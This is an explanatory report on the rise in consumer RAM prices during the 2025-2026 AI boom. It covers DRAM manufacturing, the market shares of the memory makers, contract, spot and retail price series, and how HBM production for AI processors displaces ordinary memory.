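# Why consumer RAM prices rose during the AI boom and what would bring them down

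## What RAM is, who makes it and how it is sold

Random-access memory, or RAM, is the fast memory where a computer, phone or server keeps the programs and data it is using. Its price rose several-fold between autumn 2025 and late 2026. Geerling found in *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* (2025) that the same 64-gigabyte kit cost $209 earlier in 2025 and $650 by December.

Over the same period, AI data centres took a growing share of what the world's few memory makers can produce. How much this explains the price rise depends mainly on which kinds of memory are made on the same production lines, and on who can buy them and on what terms.

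### From wafer to module

Nearly all RAM is dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM. A DRAM chip holds each bit, a one or a zero, as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it constantly, and the data disappears when the power goes off. NAND flash, the storage memory in solid-state drives, keeps its contents without power. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, the three largest DRAM makers, make both types of memory.

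Manufacture begins with a wafer, a polished silicon disc typically 12 inches across. SK hynix describes the steps in *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share offering. The factory, or "fab", oxidises the wafer and then builds the circuits layer by layer through patterning, etching, deposition and implantation, several hundred steps in all. This happens in a cleanroom, where the air is filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The maker then inspects the chips, repairs faulty ones with a laser or scraps them, cuts up the wafer, wires and encases the good chips, and tests them again. Raw wafers account for only about 10 per cent of SK hynix's cost of sales. The main difficulty in making more chips is adding fab space and machine time.

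For a PC, the finished chips then go on a small circuit board, called a module, that plugs into the computer. A common DDR5 chip stores 16 gigabits, which is 2 gigabytes. A 16-gigabyte module therefore needs eight of them, and a 32-gigabyte kit of two modules needs sixteen.

### The types of memory, and what a line can switch between

DRAM comes in several standards, most of which have DDR in their names. DDR stands for "double data rate", because the chip transfers data twice in each clock cycle.

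| Type | Main use | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4 | Older PCs and servers | The previous standard, which the largest makers are giving up |
| DDR5 | Current PCs and servers | The present standard, faster than DDR4 |
| LPDDR | Phones, thin laptops, some AI servers | Low power consumption |
| GDDR | Graphics cards | Higher bandwidth for graphics work |
| Server DRAM | Data centres and company servers | Mostly DDR4 or DDR5 chips on high-capacity modules, often with an extra chip that relays signals |
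| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | AI processors | DRAM chips in a stack, with wiring running vertically through them |

HBM is built for speed. Naji's *Total Recall*, a research note from the investment bank William Blair, puts the speed of a single stack of the HBM3E generation at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second, compared with roughly 50 to 100 gigabytes a second for a DDR5 module. Everything else in the table is called conventional DRAM.

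A single rack of Nvidia's GB300 AI computers can hold 37 terabytes of memory, part HBM and part LPDDR5X, according to TechRadar's *Why is RAM so expensive right now?* Phones also use LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory, so phone makers and AI companies are bidding for the same type of chip, regardless of what happens to HBM.

*AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) reports that the lines producing HBM also produce standard DRAM for servers and PCs. It is less clear how easily a maker can switch a line from one to the other. The most detailed account comes from anonymous replies to Xebec's forum question, *How "fungible" are memory maker fabs for switching between memory types?* According to these replies, conventional memory types share much the same process and differ in chip design, so a maker can switch between them by changing the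 design and starting new wafers, with little interruption to the fab. But a wafer takes about five months to become a packaged chip, so the change doesn't reach buyers until then.

Switching production between DDR and HBM is harder. HBM needs a modified process with extra steps for the vertical connections, as well as stacking and packaging equipment that ordinary DDR chips don't use. A shortage of packaging tools can therefore delay a move into HBM even when wafers are plentiful, and a move back to DDR leaves the stacking equipment idle. One of the forum's contributors adds that some companies make HBM and DDR in different fabs.

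Christopher Moore, a marketing vice-president at Micron, described switching as more disruptive, even among conventional chips, in an interview with Zuhair for *Micron Exclusive*. He said a fab loses output each time it stops its machines to make a different chip, so Micron was asking customers to settle for fewer memory sizes. The two accounts are compatible if a single changeover loses little output but frequent changeovers add up. Moore's account deserves some weight because Micron runs such fabs.

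Makers have considered moving capacity between HBM and DDR5 in both directions. Citing DIGITIMES, ITdaily reported in *Samsung considers shifting production from HBM to DDR after extreme price increases* that Samsung weighed making an extra 80,000 DDR5 wafers a month at the expense of HBM as DDR5 prices climbed. Campbell, in *SK Hynix to prioritise DDR5 expansion over HBM4 in new production push*, describes a plan to convert HBM3E lines to DDR5, which should be much faster than building a new site. DIGITIMES reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* that by July 2026 both Korean companies were shifting their flexible capacity towards server DDR5 and other conventional memory while keeping the HBM volumes they had already promised.

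Production figures would be better evidence than these press reports of intentions, but the reports suggest that HBM is not the only product competing with PC memory. Server modules also use DDR5 chips, so switching a production line from HBM back to DDR5 may do little for people building PCs. Campbell expected the big data-centre operators and the wider AI industry to buy much of the new output.

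### The makers

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron now control less than 95 per cent of world supply, the usual estimate, which appears in *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. That estimate was about right in mid-2025. The table gives shares of DRAM revenue from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The figures for the latest quarter are also Counterpoint's, as reported by 박 (2026) in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

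| Maker | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (South Korea) | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| SK hynix (South Korea) | 39% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron (United States) | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | 4% | 10% | 9% |

TrendForce, the other market researcher the industry follows, found nearly the same market shares for the third quarter of 2026: 37.8 per cent for Samsung, 28.7 for SK hynix and 20.6 for Micron, or 87 per cent together. The market was worth $192.6 billion that quarter. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports these figures.

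These are shares of revenue, so they are a poor guide to how many chips each company produces. A company that sells more expensive products, or raises its prices faster than its rivals, gains share without making more memory. TrendForce, for example, traced SK hynix's jump between the second and third quarters to sharp price increases for cloud companies, the large operators of data centres such as Amazon and Microsoft.

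CXMT has roughly doubled its share in a year, but many Western buyers cannot easily buy from it. The Pentagon lists it among firms it links to China's military, and US export rules restrict it further. According to CSIS, Apple has argued that it should be allowed to use Chinese memory in products that raise no security concern. Buyers of HBM have even less choice. Counterpoint Research attributes that entire market in the second quarter of 2026 to the big three, with SK hynix at 50 per cent, Samsung at 33 and Micron at 18 (the figures are rounded).

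Among the small Taiwanese firms, Nanya took about 2 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, Winbond under 1 per cent, and PSMC about a tenth of 1 per cent from its own products. They rely largely on business that the big three give up. According to TechRadar, Micron and others had begun announcing the end of production for several DDR4 and LPDDR4 parts even before the AI boom reached its present scale, because the old lines earned less and took up useful space. Nanya and Winbond gained customers for DDR4 and the still older DDR3, and got higher prices as a result, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

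They cannot make up for a large shortage, though. TrendForce put the capacity of Nanya's Fab 5A at around 60,000 wafers a month, less than the 80,000 that Samsung was reportedly thinking of moving between products.

### From the factory to the buyer

Most memory is not sold through shops. SK hynix, for example, sells mainly through its own subsidiaries, directly to manufacturers of PCs, phones, servers and AI processors, and has reduced its use of distributors. In the first quarter of 2026, its two largest customers accounted for 14.8 and 12.4 per cent of its revenue.

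Larger customers also get easier credit terms. SK hynix reviews and adjusts credit limits for global manufacturers, while smaller manufacturers and distributors must pay in cash and can typically get credit only up to the value of their collateral. PC companies such as Dell and ASUS buy memory directly from the maker and build it into their machines, so most consumers pay for RAM as part of the price of a laptop.

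People who build or upgrade their own PCs get RAM through a longer supply chain. A module brand such as Corsair or G.Skill buys chips, has them mounted on boards, and sells the finished modules through retailers like Amazon and Newegg. Samsung sells its own modules and also supplies chips to rival brands.

Micron did the same under the name Crucial until it announced in late 2025 that it would leave the business, with shipments ending in February 2026. TechRadar said this removed a brand that had held competitors' prices down and left only Samsung and SK hynix as large suppliers to consumers. Micron does still serve consumers through PC and phone manufacturers, as Moore objected, but its announcement said it was leaving to improve supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments", a description that doesn't fit the home PC market.

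Common ownership is apparently no protection either. Samsung could not even buy RAM from itself for its own smartphones, Geerling wrote in December 2025.

### Contract, spot and retail prices

A headline about "the price of RAM" may refer to any of three prices, which can change by very different amounts in the same month.

The contract price is the price a large buyer and a memory maker agree on, usually for a month or a quarter. Cloud companies, PC manufacturers and phone manufacturers pay it, and most memory is sold at this price. Buyers have traditionally had less certainty than the word "contract" suggests. SK hynix states that it and its customers typically settle quantities and prices at the time of purchase, based on market conditions. Long-term agreements, which run for several years and often limit the price, have begun to give buyers more certainty. TrendForce estimated, in figures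 published by Evertiq, that price ceilings in such agreements covered nearly half of purchase volumes by late 2026. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) adds that these agreements make large buyers less dependent on the spot market.

The spot price is the price of individual chips traded for immediate delivery. Module brands, small device makers and traders pay it, as do larger companies whose contracts don't cover all the chips they need. The spot market is small and volatile. Its prices react within days, so they are a useful early signal but an unreliable measure of what most buyers pay.

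The retail price is what consumers pay for a finished kit. It includes the board, testing, and the margins of the brand and the shop, and it reflects when the seller bought its stock. A single price reading can be very misleading. MemRadar's *CORSAIR Vengeance RGB DDR5 32GB 6000MHz CL38 Price History* lists one kit at both $749 and $569.95 within the first five days of December 2026.

Chips now appear to make up most of the retail price of RAM. Counterpoint put the average selling price of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 a gigabit. At that rate, the 256 gigabits in a 32-gigabyte kit would cost about $486, while the Corsair kit sold for an average of about $472 in September. The industry average includes HBM and server memory, so Corsair presumably paid less for its chips, or was still using stock from before the latest increases. Even so, the kit would still be expensive if a shop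 or a brand gave up its entire margin.

A laptop buyer pays the contract price indirectly, through the manufacturer. The manufacturer can absorb an increase for a while or pass it on, as the laptop company Framework did in December 2025 when it raised the price of its DDR5 upgrades by 50 per cent. A year later, TrendForce judged that PC and phone manufacturers were close to the limit of what they could absorb.

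### Why supply cannot grow within a few months

Makers can get more memory in two ways: more bits from each wafer, or more wafers.

Memory makers can get more bits from each wafer by moving to a newer process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with finer circuit lines, so that more chips fit on the same disc. For decades this has been the main reason memory got cheaper. The move requires new machines but no new building, and SK hynix says the wait for those machines can exceed a year in busy periods. Finer lines also require more processing steps, so each wafer spends longer in the fab. A production line also makes less while engineers refit it.

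Making more wafers requires more machines and, once the existing cleanrooms are full, more cleanroom space. Makers have no spare capacity to use first. SK hynix runs its fabs at full utilisation, 24 hours a day, 365 days a year. New cleanroom space takes years to build. Moore pointed out that the maker then has to install the tools, and customers have to test and approve the chips.

Even after a fab is built, it takes months to supply any chips. SK hynix opened the cleanroom of its M15X fab in Cheongju in October 2025 and started its first wafers in the first quarter of 2026. If processing and packaging take about five months, the first chips could not have shipped before the summer, and the company planned to raise volumes gradually after that.

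Figures for the third quarter of 2026 are consistent with this. Prices had been soaring for about a year, so makers had had time to respond and a strong incentive to sell all they could produce. Yet bit shipments, the quantity of memory sold, grew by only about 4 per cent, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 박. TrendForce reported that DRAM revenue rose 24.5 per cent over the quarter, and higher prices accounted for nearly all of the difference.

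## The price record from 2024 to late 2026

The price rise began from a glut. In late 2024 makers had more memory than they could sell, and prices were falling.

The usual benchmark for contract prices is an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs, which TrendForce's price service, DRAMeXchange, has tracked since June 2016. Its price fell from $2.10 in July 2024 to $1.35 in late November, according to TrendForce's *Conventional DRAM Prices Plunge Amid Oversupply, Raising Concerns for Taiwanese Firms* (2024). Asia Business Daily's *November DRAM and NAND Prices Fall Most Sharply This Year* reported a 20.6 per cent drop in November alone. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip fell less, from $4.65 in July to $3.90. TrendForce's *Weak Demand Outlook and Rising Inventory and Supply Pressure DRAM Prices Down* (2024) forecast further falls in 2025.

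### DDR4 rose first

Prices began rising in the spring of 2025, led by the older DDR4 memory. The price of the benchmark DDR4 chip rose for the 19th month in a row in October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*), so the first increase came in April 2025. Spot prices seem to have started rising slightly earlier. TechSpot dates the last monthly fall before the rally to February 2025 and gives a price of $3.20 for a 16-gigabit DDR4 chip early that year.

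Makers were retiring DDR4 at the time. Announcing the end of a chip's production can raise its price even when demand for finished devices is weak, because buyers who still need the chip rush to place last orders while supply shrinks. Makers were still phasing out DDR4 more than a year later. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (July 2026) found that the DDR4 capacity Taiwanese firms were adding did not make up for the big makers' cuts.

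By October 2026 DDR4, though obsolete, cost more per gigabit than DDR5, a reversal of the usual order. In November 2024 DDR4 had cost about 17 cents a gigabit and DDR5 about 24 cents. In October 2026 the benchmark DDR4 chip reached $27.50, or $3.44 a gigabit (财联社, *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续*, 2026). The 16-gigabit DDR5 chip sold in large lots for about $52 that month, or about $3.25 a gigabit (东方财富网, *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价*, 2026).

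### The take-off in autumn 2025

DDR5 and server memory followed in the autumn. On 29 October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast for the fourth quarter because cloud companies were ordering more. Even the new forecast was far too low. These are TrendForce's figures for the quarterly change in conventional DRAM contract prices:

| Quarter | Forecast | Later figure |
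|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, then 18–23% | 45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, then 90–95% | 93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 13–18% (estimate, early October) |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | |

I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* gives the result for late 2025, and TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) gives the result for early 2026. Rojas gives the two forecasts for the first quarter. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives the October estimate and the last forecast.

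Only a forecast is available for the second quarter of 2026, but it was probably about right. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* describes the growth in bit shipments that quarter as modest, so most of the revenue growth must have come from higher prices. Compounding the four quarterly changes from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 puts conventional DRAM contract prices at 5.0 to 5.7 times their level a year earlier.

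Shop prices at first rose faster than contract prices. A Corsair 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost $134.99 in September 2025 and more than $420 in early December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Here's why HBM is coming for your PC's RAM*. Its price more than tripled in a quarter when contract prices rose by half. Module brands were exposed to the spot market, where prices moved faster, and shops can change their prices overnight.

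Tom's Hardware found that prices for several DDR4 kits and the slower DDR5 kits leveled off in January, using data from PCPartPicker, a site that tracks PC part prices. Prices for faster DDR5 kits were still rising slowly.

### Record rises and a spring dip

Contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, the steepest rise in the table. The spot market then weakened while buyers waited for the next round of contract prices. TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026) recorded a fall in the price of the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip from $34.00 to $33.96 in the last week of March. Sellers were cutting their prices, but module makers bought only small amounts, at well below the going rate.

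TechSpot reported a larger change over the month, with 16-gigabit DDR4 chips falling about 5 per cent to $74.10 and 16-gigabit DDR5 chips falling to $37.20. It said both types still cost roughly 20 times their early-2025 prices. That is consistent with the 23-times figure for DDR4, but it would be right for DDR5 only if spot prices in early 2025 were less than half the $3.90 that contract buyers were paying in November 2024.

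The evidence for a fall in retail prices was weak, and contract prices did not fall. PC Gamer's *Trendforce says DDR5 RAM kit prices have fallen 'sharply'* pointed out that TrendForce's report of "sharp" retail falls in the United States, Europe and China drew partly on informal checks by the technology site WCCFTech. The magazine's own example, a 32-gigabyte Kingston kit, had swung between about $515 and $657 since February and spent most of that time at the lower price. PC Gamer's *Yes, some DDR5 RAM prices have dropped recently* reported that another kit had dropped to $370 in early March, before the Google announcement that people were blaming for the falls.

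DDR5 soon recovered. Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update* describes sellers repeatedly raising their quotes and buyers raising their bids to fill urgent orders, while DDR4 trading stayed slow. Read's *Memory Spot Price Update* reports another lull around the middle of the year, when buyers resisted higher quotes and DDR4 gained only 0.28 per cent. By 21 July, DDR5 modules were at record spot prices again, according to Han's (2026) *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs as China-made dies narrow price*.

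DDR4 contract prices lagged well behind spot prices. The 8-gigabit chip was already trading at $34 on the spot market in March, but its contract price had reached only $27.50 by October. Some of the summer's contract increases therefore brought contract prices closer to what spot buyers had been paying for months.

### Slower rises in late 2026

From the summer, contract prices rose by between a tenth and a fifth each quarter. DIGITIMES called the slowdown sharp (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). In October the price of the benchmark DDR4 chip rose 5.8 per cent, and that of the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 4 per cent to its tenth monthly record in a row. PC memory prices were rising a little faster than the rest, and TrendForce forecast a fourth-quarter increase of 13 to 18 per cent for them, according to 财联社.

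The percentage increases are smaller partly because the starting price is much higher. A 10 per cent rise on a $48 DDR5 chip adds $4.80, which is more than the chip's full price in November 2024.

### What shoppers paid

Three kinds of retail series cover the period, and they measure different things.

Gamers Nexus, a hardware review outlet, averaged prices from a sample of product listings. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) reports that between September 2025 and September 2026, prices rose by 363 per cent for 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits, to 4.63 times their earlier level, and by 294 per cent for 32-gigabyte DDR4 kits. It also reports that 64-gigabyte DDR5-6000 kits rose from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400. It puts that increase at about 483 per cent, which matches the top of the range; the increase to the bottom of the range is 442 per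 cent.

PCPartPicker also publishes average prices. According to SlashGear's *Are Ram Prices Slowing Down?*, it covers Amazon, Newegg, Best Buy, Micro Center and other retailers, and groups kits by generation and size. Its graphs are the best evidence that DDR5 prices were stable before they rose sharply. TechRadar read them as showing two common types of 64-gigabyte kit just above $200 for most of 18 months. Geerling read a starting price nearer $150 from the same site, rising to about $500 by December 2025, so figures read from these graphs are approximate.

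Tom's Hardware tracks the cheapest kit on sale in the United States because average prices became too noisy to be useful (*32GB of DDR5 now costs $375 minimum*). The cheapest 32 gigabytes of DDR5 cost around $320 for some time, then $375 in June 2026. *RAM-Preise* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that by early December the cheapest DDR5-6000 kits cost $430 to $440, compared with about $72 before the shortage.

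Pritchard (2026), in *RAM Prices in 2027*, put the average US price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit at about $675 in late November, roughly 55 per cent above the lowest price. An average can include kits from third-party sellers at prices few people pay, and it can jump when the cheap kits sell out, even if no seller has changed a price. The lowest price may depend on one little-known brand. The $375 price in June, for example, was for four Silicon Power kits with a promotional code.

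Comparing today's lowest price with the lowest ever recorded also exaggerates the rise, because the record low is the best deal from any day over several years. Tom's Hardware lists record lows between $68 and $87 for different 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits, so a current price of $435 is 5 to 6.4 times the record low, depending on which kit's low is used.

The price per gigabyte also varied with kit size. *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少* (佐藤, 2026), a survey of shops in Tokyo's Akihabara electronics district, found that a 128-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost 550,000 yen in early November 2026, while one 32-gigabyte kit was still available for under 60,000 yen, less than half as much per gigabyte. Similarly, in the Gamers Nexus figures, prices rose faster for 64-gigabyte kits than for 32-gigabyte ones.

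Tax can also distort price comparisons. Jakobi gives German prices from about €490, including value-added tax, against €67 before the shortage, a figure converted from the untaxed US price. Without the 19 per cent German tax, the new price is about €412, which is close to six times the old one, the same multiple as in the United States. Leaving the tax in makes the rise look more than sevenfold.

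### Why published multiples range from 4 to 20

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of product and starting date.

| Series | Start | End | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 8-gigabit chip, contract | $1.35, November 2024 | $27.50, October 2026 | 20.4 |
| Same chip | $2.10, July 2024 | $27.50, October 2026 | 13.1 |
| Same chip | $2.90, June 2016 | $27.50, October 2026 | 9.5 |
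| DDR5 16-gigabit chip, contract | $3.90, November 2024 | $48, September 2026 | 12.3 |
| Same chip | $8.70, October 2025 | $48, September 2026 | 5.5 |
| 32 GB DDR5 kit, average of listings | September 2025 | September 2026 | 4.6 |
| 32 GB DDR5 kit, lowest price | About $72, before the shortage | $430–440, December 2026 | 6.0 |

The $8.70 and $48 figures come from Fortune, as cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. They suggest that the DDR5 chip's price had already more than doubled by October 2025, so measuring from that month leaves out part of the rise. Measuring from November 2024 exaggerates it, since prices were then near the bottom of a slump. The retail series' range of 4.6 to 6 times is the most relevant to what the shortage did to the cost of a PC upgrade.

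Price claims made during the panic deserve less weight. In November 2025 the PC builder CyberPowerPC said contract prices had risen 500 per cent since early October. Tom's Hardware printed that figure alongside one from another report, a rise of 171.8 per cent over a year. Both could be true only if they referred to different products or kinds of purchase, and neither is close to TrendForce's 45 to 50 per cent for the quarter.

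The mismatch between contract and retail prices is stranger. At the November 2024 contract price, the sixteen DDR5 chips in a 32-gigabyte kit cost $62, which is consistent with a cheap kit selling for $72. At $48 each, the same chips cost $768, far more than the cheapest finished kit and above even Pritchard's average.

Kit makers therefore can't all be paying the benchmark price. Older stock may be only part of the reason. TrendForce noted in July that chipmakers were still delivering volumes already agreed with module brands for 2026, perhaps on better terms, and Han reported the same month that the price gap for Chinese-made chips was narrowing. If old stock and old deals explain most of the mismatch, shop prices could keep rising for a while after contract prices level off.

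### How much of the revenue growth was price

Revenue figures offer a check that doesn't depend on any single chip or kit. Counterpoint reported that global DRAM revenue was 369 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or 4.69 times as high, and that shipments were up about 4 per cent. Revenue equals the number of bits sold multiplied by the average revenue per bit, so:

4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

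On these figures, makers earned about 4.5 times as much for each bit. TrendForce's data support the revenue part of this calculation. TrendForce (2025) put the market at $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Evertiq reported TrendForce's figure for a year later as $192.6 billion, 4.65 times as much.

The shipment figure is less certain than the revenue figure. Counterpoint's analyst said that shipments rose about 4 per cent in the quarter, which probably means since the previous quarter, while the revenue figure covers a year. If shipments had grown by 4 per cent in each of the four quarters, they would have risen 17 per cent over the year, and revenue per bit would be 4.0 times its level a year earlier. A fairer estimate is therefore 4 to 4.5 times.

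Revenue per bit is an imperfect measure of price, because it also changes when customers buy a different mix of products. Suppose server memory costs $2.50 a gigabit and PC memory $1.50, and makers sell equal amounts of each. The average is $2.00. If servers then take 70 per cent of the bits, the average rises to $2.20, although neither price has changed. Makers shifted towards servers in 2026, which probably explains some of the measured increase. Samsung's average price rose in the third quarter partly because it shipped more HBM4, the newest generation of HBM.

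HBM, by contrast, held the average down. Its prices fell over the year to the second quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in GamesBeat, and TechInsights found it selling at nearly the same price as conventional DRAM. By the third quarter HBM revenue had nearly doubled, presumably over the year, while total revenue had more than quadrupled. If HBM brought in roughly a fifth of revenue in 2025, conventional DRAM revenue must have risen about 5.4 times. The average therefore understates the price rise for conventional DRAM, which helps explain why it is lower than the 5.0 to 5.7 times from TrendForce's quarterly contract figures.

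### What the timing says about the cause

The price of the benchmark DDR4 chip started rising about six months before TrendForce raised its forecast because of cloud orders. The makers' withdrawal from DDR4 explains that first stage better than a sudden rush of AI orders. AI may still have contributed indirectly, since makers were dropping DDR4 in favour of products that earned more, and AI was making some of those products more profitable. Price data alone cannot show how much of the rise was due to AI.

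In the later stage, total shipments grew slightly as prices rose. A supply cut alone should have reduced shipments, so customers as a group must have wanted more memory than before at any given price. Prices alone don't show who those customers were, because a cloud company filling a data centre and a PC maker stockpiling chips for next year push the price up in the same way. Geerling noted in December 2025 that Lenovo had admitted to stockpiling.

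TechSpot, citing DIGITIMES, attributed the spring dip partly to distributors selling chips they had stockpiled at the start of the rally, so some of the earlier demand on the spot market had come from buyers who planned to resell the memory.

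## Factory figures on how AI memory displaces ordinary RAM

Each wafer a maker uses for HBM leaves one fewer for DDR5. HBM also yields far fewer usable bits per wafer, about a third as many by Micron's account, so the industry makes less memory in total when it makes more HBM. The trade ratio measures this loss as the number of bits of conventional DRAM a maker gives up for each bit of HBM it produces.

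### How makers build HBM

An HBM stack consists of 8, 12 or 16 memory dies (a die is a chip before packaging) on top of a base die, which connects them to the AI processor. ServeTheHome's report on a conference talk, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), lists the packaging steps in order. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains each step.

An HBM maker starts with much the same memory circuits as ordinary DRAM, then etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry data and power up and down the finished stack, and SK hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 of them. They take up room that could have held memory cells, so an HBM die is larger than a DDR5 die with the same capacity.

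Next, the maker fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds away the back until the copper shows, and adds tiny solder bumps to both faces. An HBM4 stack is only 775 micrometres tall, so adding layers requires thinner dies, which warp and break more easily.

The maker then cuts up the wafers and bonds the dies into stacks. One bad bond can ruin a whole stack, including its working dies. If each bond succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all eight bonds in a stack succeed 92 per cent of the time (0.99 to the eighth power), and all twelve succeed 89 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per bond, the figure for twelve drops to 69 per cent. Patel and colleagues, who calculate yield this way, warn that real losses can be worse because small misalignments add up. They think makers lose even more dies before stacking, partly because the vias have to deliver enough power to every layer.

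The base die used to come from a DRAM wafer too. TechInsights' teardown *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* found 13 dies in a Samsung HBM3E stack, 12 for memory and one base die. For HBM4, Samsung and SK hynix have moved the base die to the kind of process used for processors, while Micron still makes its own, according to Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) in *ISSCC 2026*. Samsung's and SK hynix's base dies therefore no longer use up DRAM wafers. *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026) reports that HBM4 base dies took 50 to 60 per cent of Samsung's 4nm capacity in August.

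Finally, the maker tests each finished stack before it goes beside a processor, since one faulty stack could waste the whole package. According to Wu (2024), in *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, HBM takes 1.5 to 2 months longer to produce than DDR5, and more than two quarters from first wafer to final packaging.

### Where the figure of three comes from

Area, yield and the base die together determine the trade ratio:

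trade ratio = area per bit × base-die factor ÷ yield

Area and yield here are relative to ordinary DRAM. For an eight-die stack with a base die of similar size, also from a DRAM wafer, the base-die factor is 9 ÷ 8, or 1.125. Three sets of published figures give these results:

| Area figure from | Relative area per bit | Relative yield | Trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, March 2024 | 1.35–1.45 | 0.70–0.80 | 1.9–2.3 |
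| TrendForce, May 2024 | 1.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 2.7–3.2 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 1.85 | 0.70–0.80 (Wu's figures) | 2.6–3.0 |

The middle row uses TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024), which gives HBM yields of 50 to 60 per cent. The relative yield assumes a 90 per cent yield for ordinary DRAM. Wu also works for TrendForce, so the firm published figures two months apart that imply quite different ratios. HBM3E was just entering volume production that spring, which may explain some of the difference.

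The area figure in the last row is the closest to an independent chip measurement. Patel and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that an SK hynix DDR4 chip holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while SK hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16. HBM3 therefore takes up 1.85 times as much area per bit, before yield losses. This is a rough guide because it uses DDR4 rather than DDR5.

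They attribute the extra area to the vias, but the circuits for fast access probably account for some of it. GDDR7 graphics memory has no stack, yet Ahmad and colleagues found that it usually holds only about 70 per cent as many bits per square millimetre as LPDDR5X. GDDR7 needs the additional area for its fast-access circuits.

Yield is harder to check. The dies in a finished stack can be measured with the right equipment, but the stack doesn't show how many dies the maker threw away. The most direct statements of the whole ratio therefore come from companies that sell HBM, above all Micron. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, gave a ratio of 3 to 1 with DDR5 in Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). In August 2026 the company repeated that HBM3E needs about three times as much silicon for the same capacity, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory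 Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Micron profits from the shortage, so it has an obvious reason to blame physical limits for it. TechInsights' *Behind the Headlines* also gives a ratio of more than three, but without measurements.

Cost models give a less precise check on the wafer ratio. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, by mkwsemiconductors, estimates that HBM3 costs about 3.5 times as much to make as DDR5. That cost includes stacking and testing as well as wafers, so it fits a wafer ratio of three or a little less. A ratio between 2.5 and 3 looks safe for HBM3 and HBM3E, and Micron's round number is at most a mild exaggeration.

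### Why the ratio could keep rising

Mehrotra said the ratio rises with each generation of HBM. Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, repeated this in May 2026, and by then the ratio was "more than three", according to Otto (2026) in *Micron*. *MU (2025 - Q3)* reports that the ratio for HBM4 is moving towards 4, but it is a weak source because it is an automated summary of an earlier Micron earnings call.

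HBM4's design gives this some support. It doubles the data connections from 1,024 to 2,048 and the memory banks on each die from 128 to 256. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) attributed the larger HBM4 die to the extra connections. Samsung moved to a finer process for its HBM4 dies, and Ahmad and colleagues explain that the smaller memory cells freed space for the additional vias. In DDR5, a maker can use that space for more bits, so the gap in bit density between the two products widens even though both benefit from the new process.

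Taller stacks also raise the ratio, because they need more bonds and thinner dies. Other changes lower it. Moving the base die off DRAM wafers saves one die in 13 on a twelve-die stack, and yields improve with practice. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026) relays a report that Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from about 60 to nearly 80 per cent in six months. If so, Samsung needed about a quarter fewer wafers for each good stack. The ratio probably jumps when a new generation starts and then falls as the maker learns to produce it, so it can rise from one generation to the next without rising every year.

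### HBM's share of DRAM wafers

The trade ratio matters more as HBM takes more wafers. TrendForce has published the most complete series:

| End of year | Share of DRAM wafers | Share of DRAM bits | Implied trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14% | 5% | |
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

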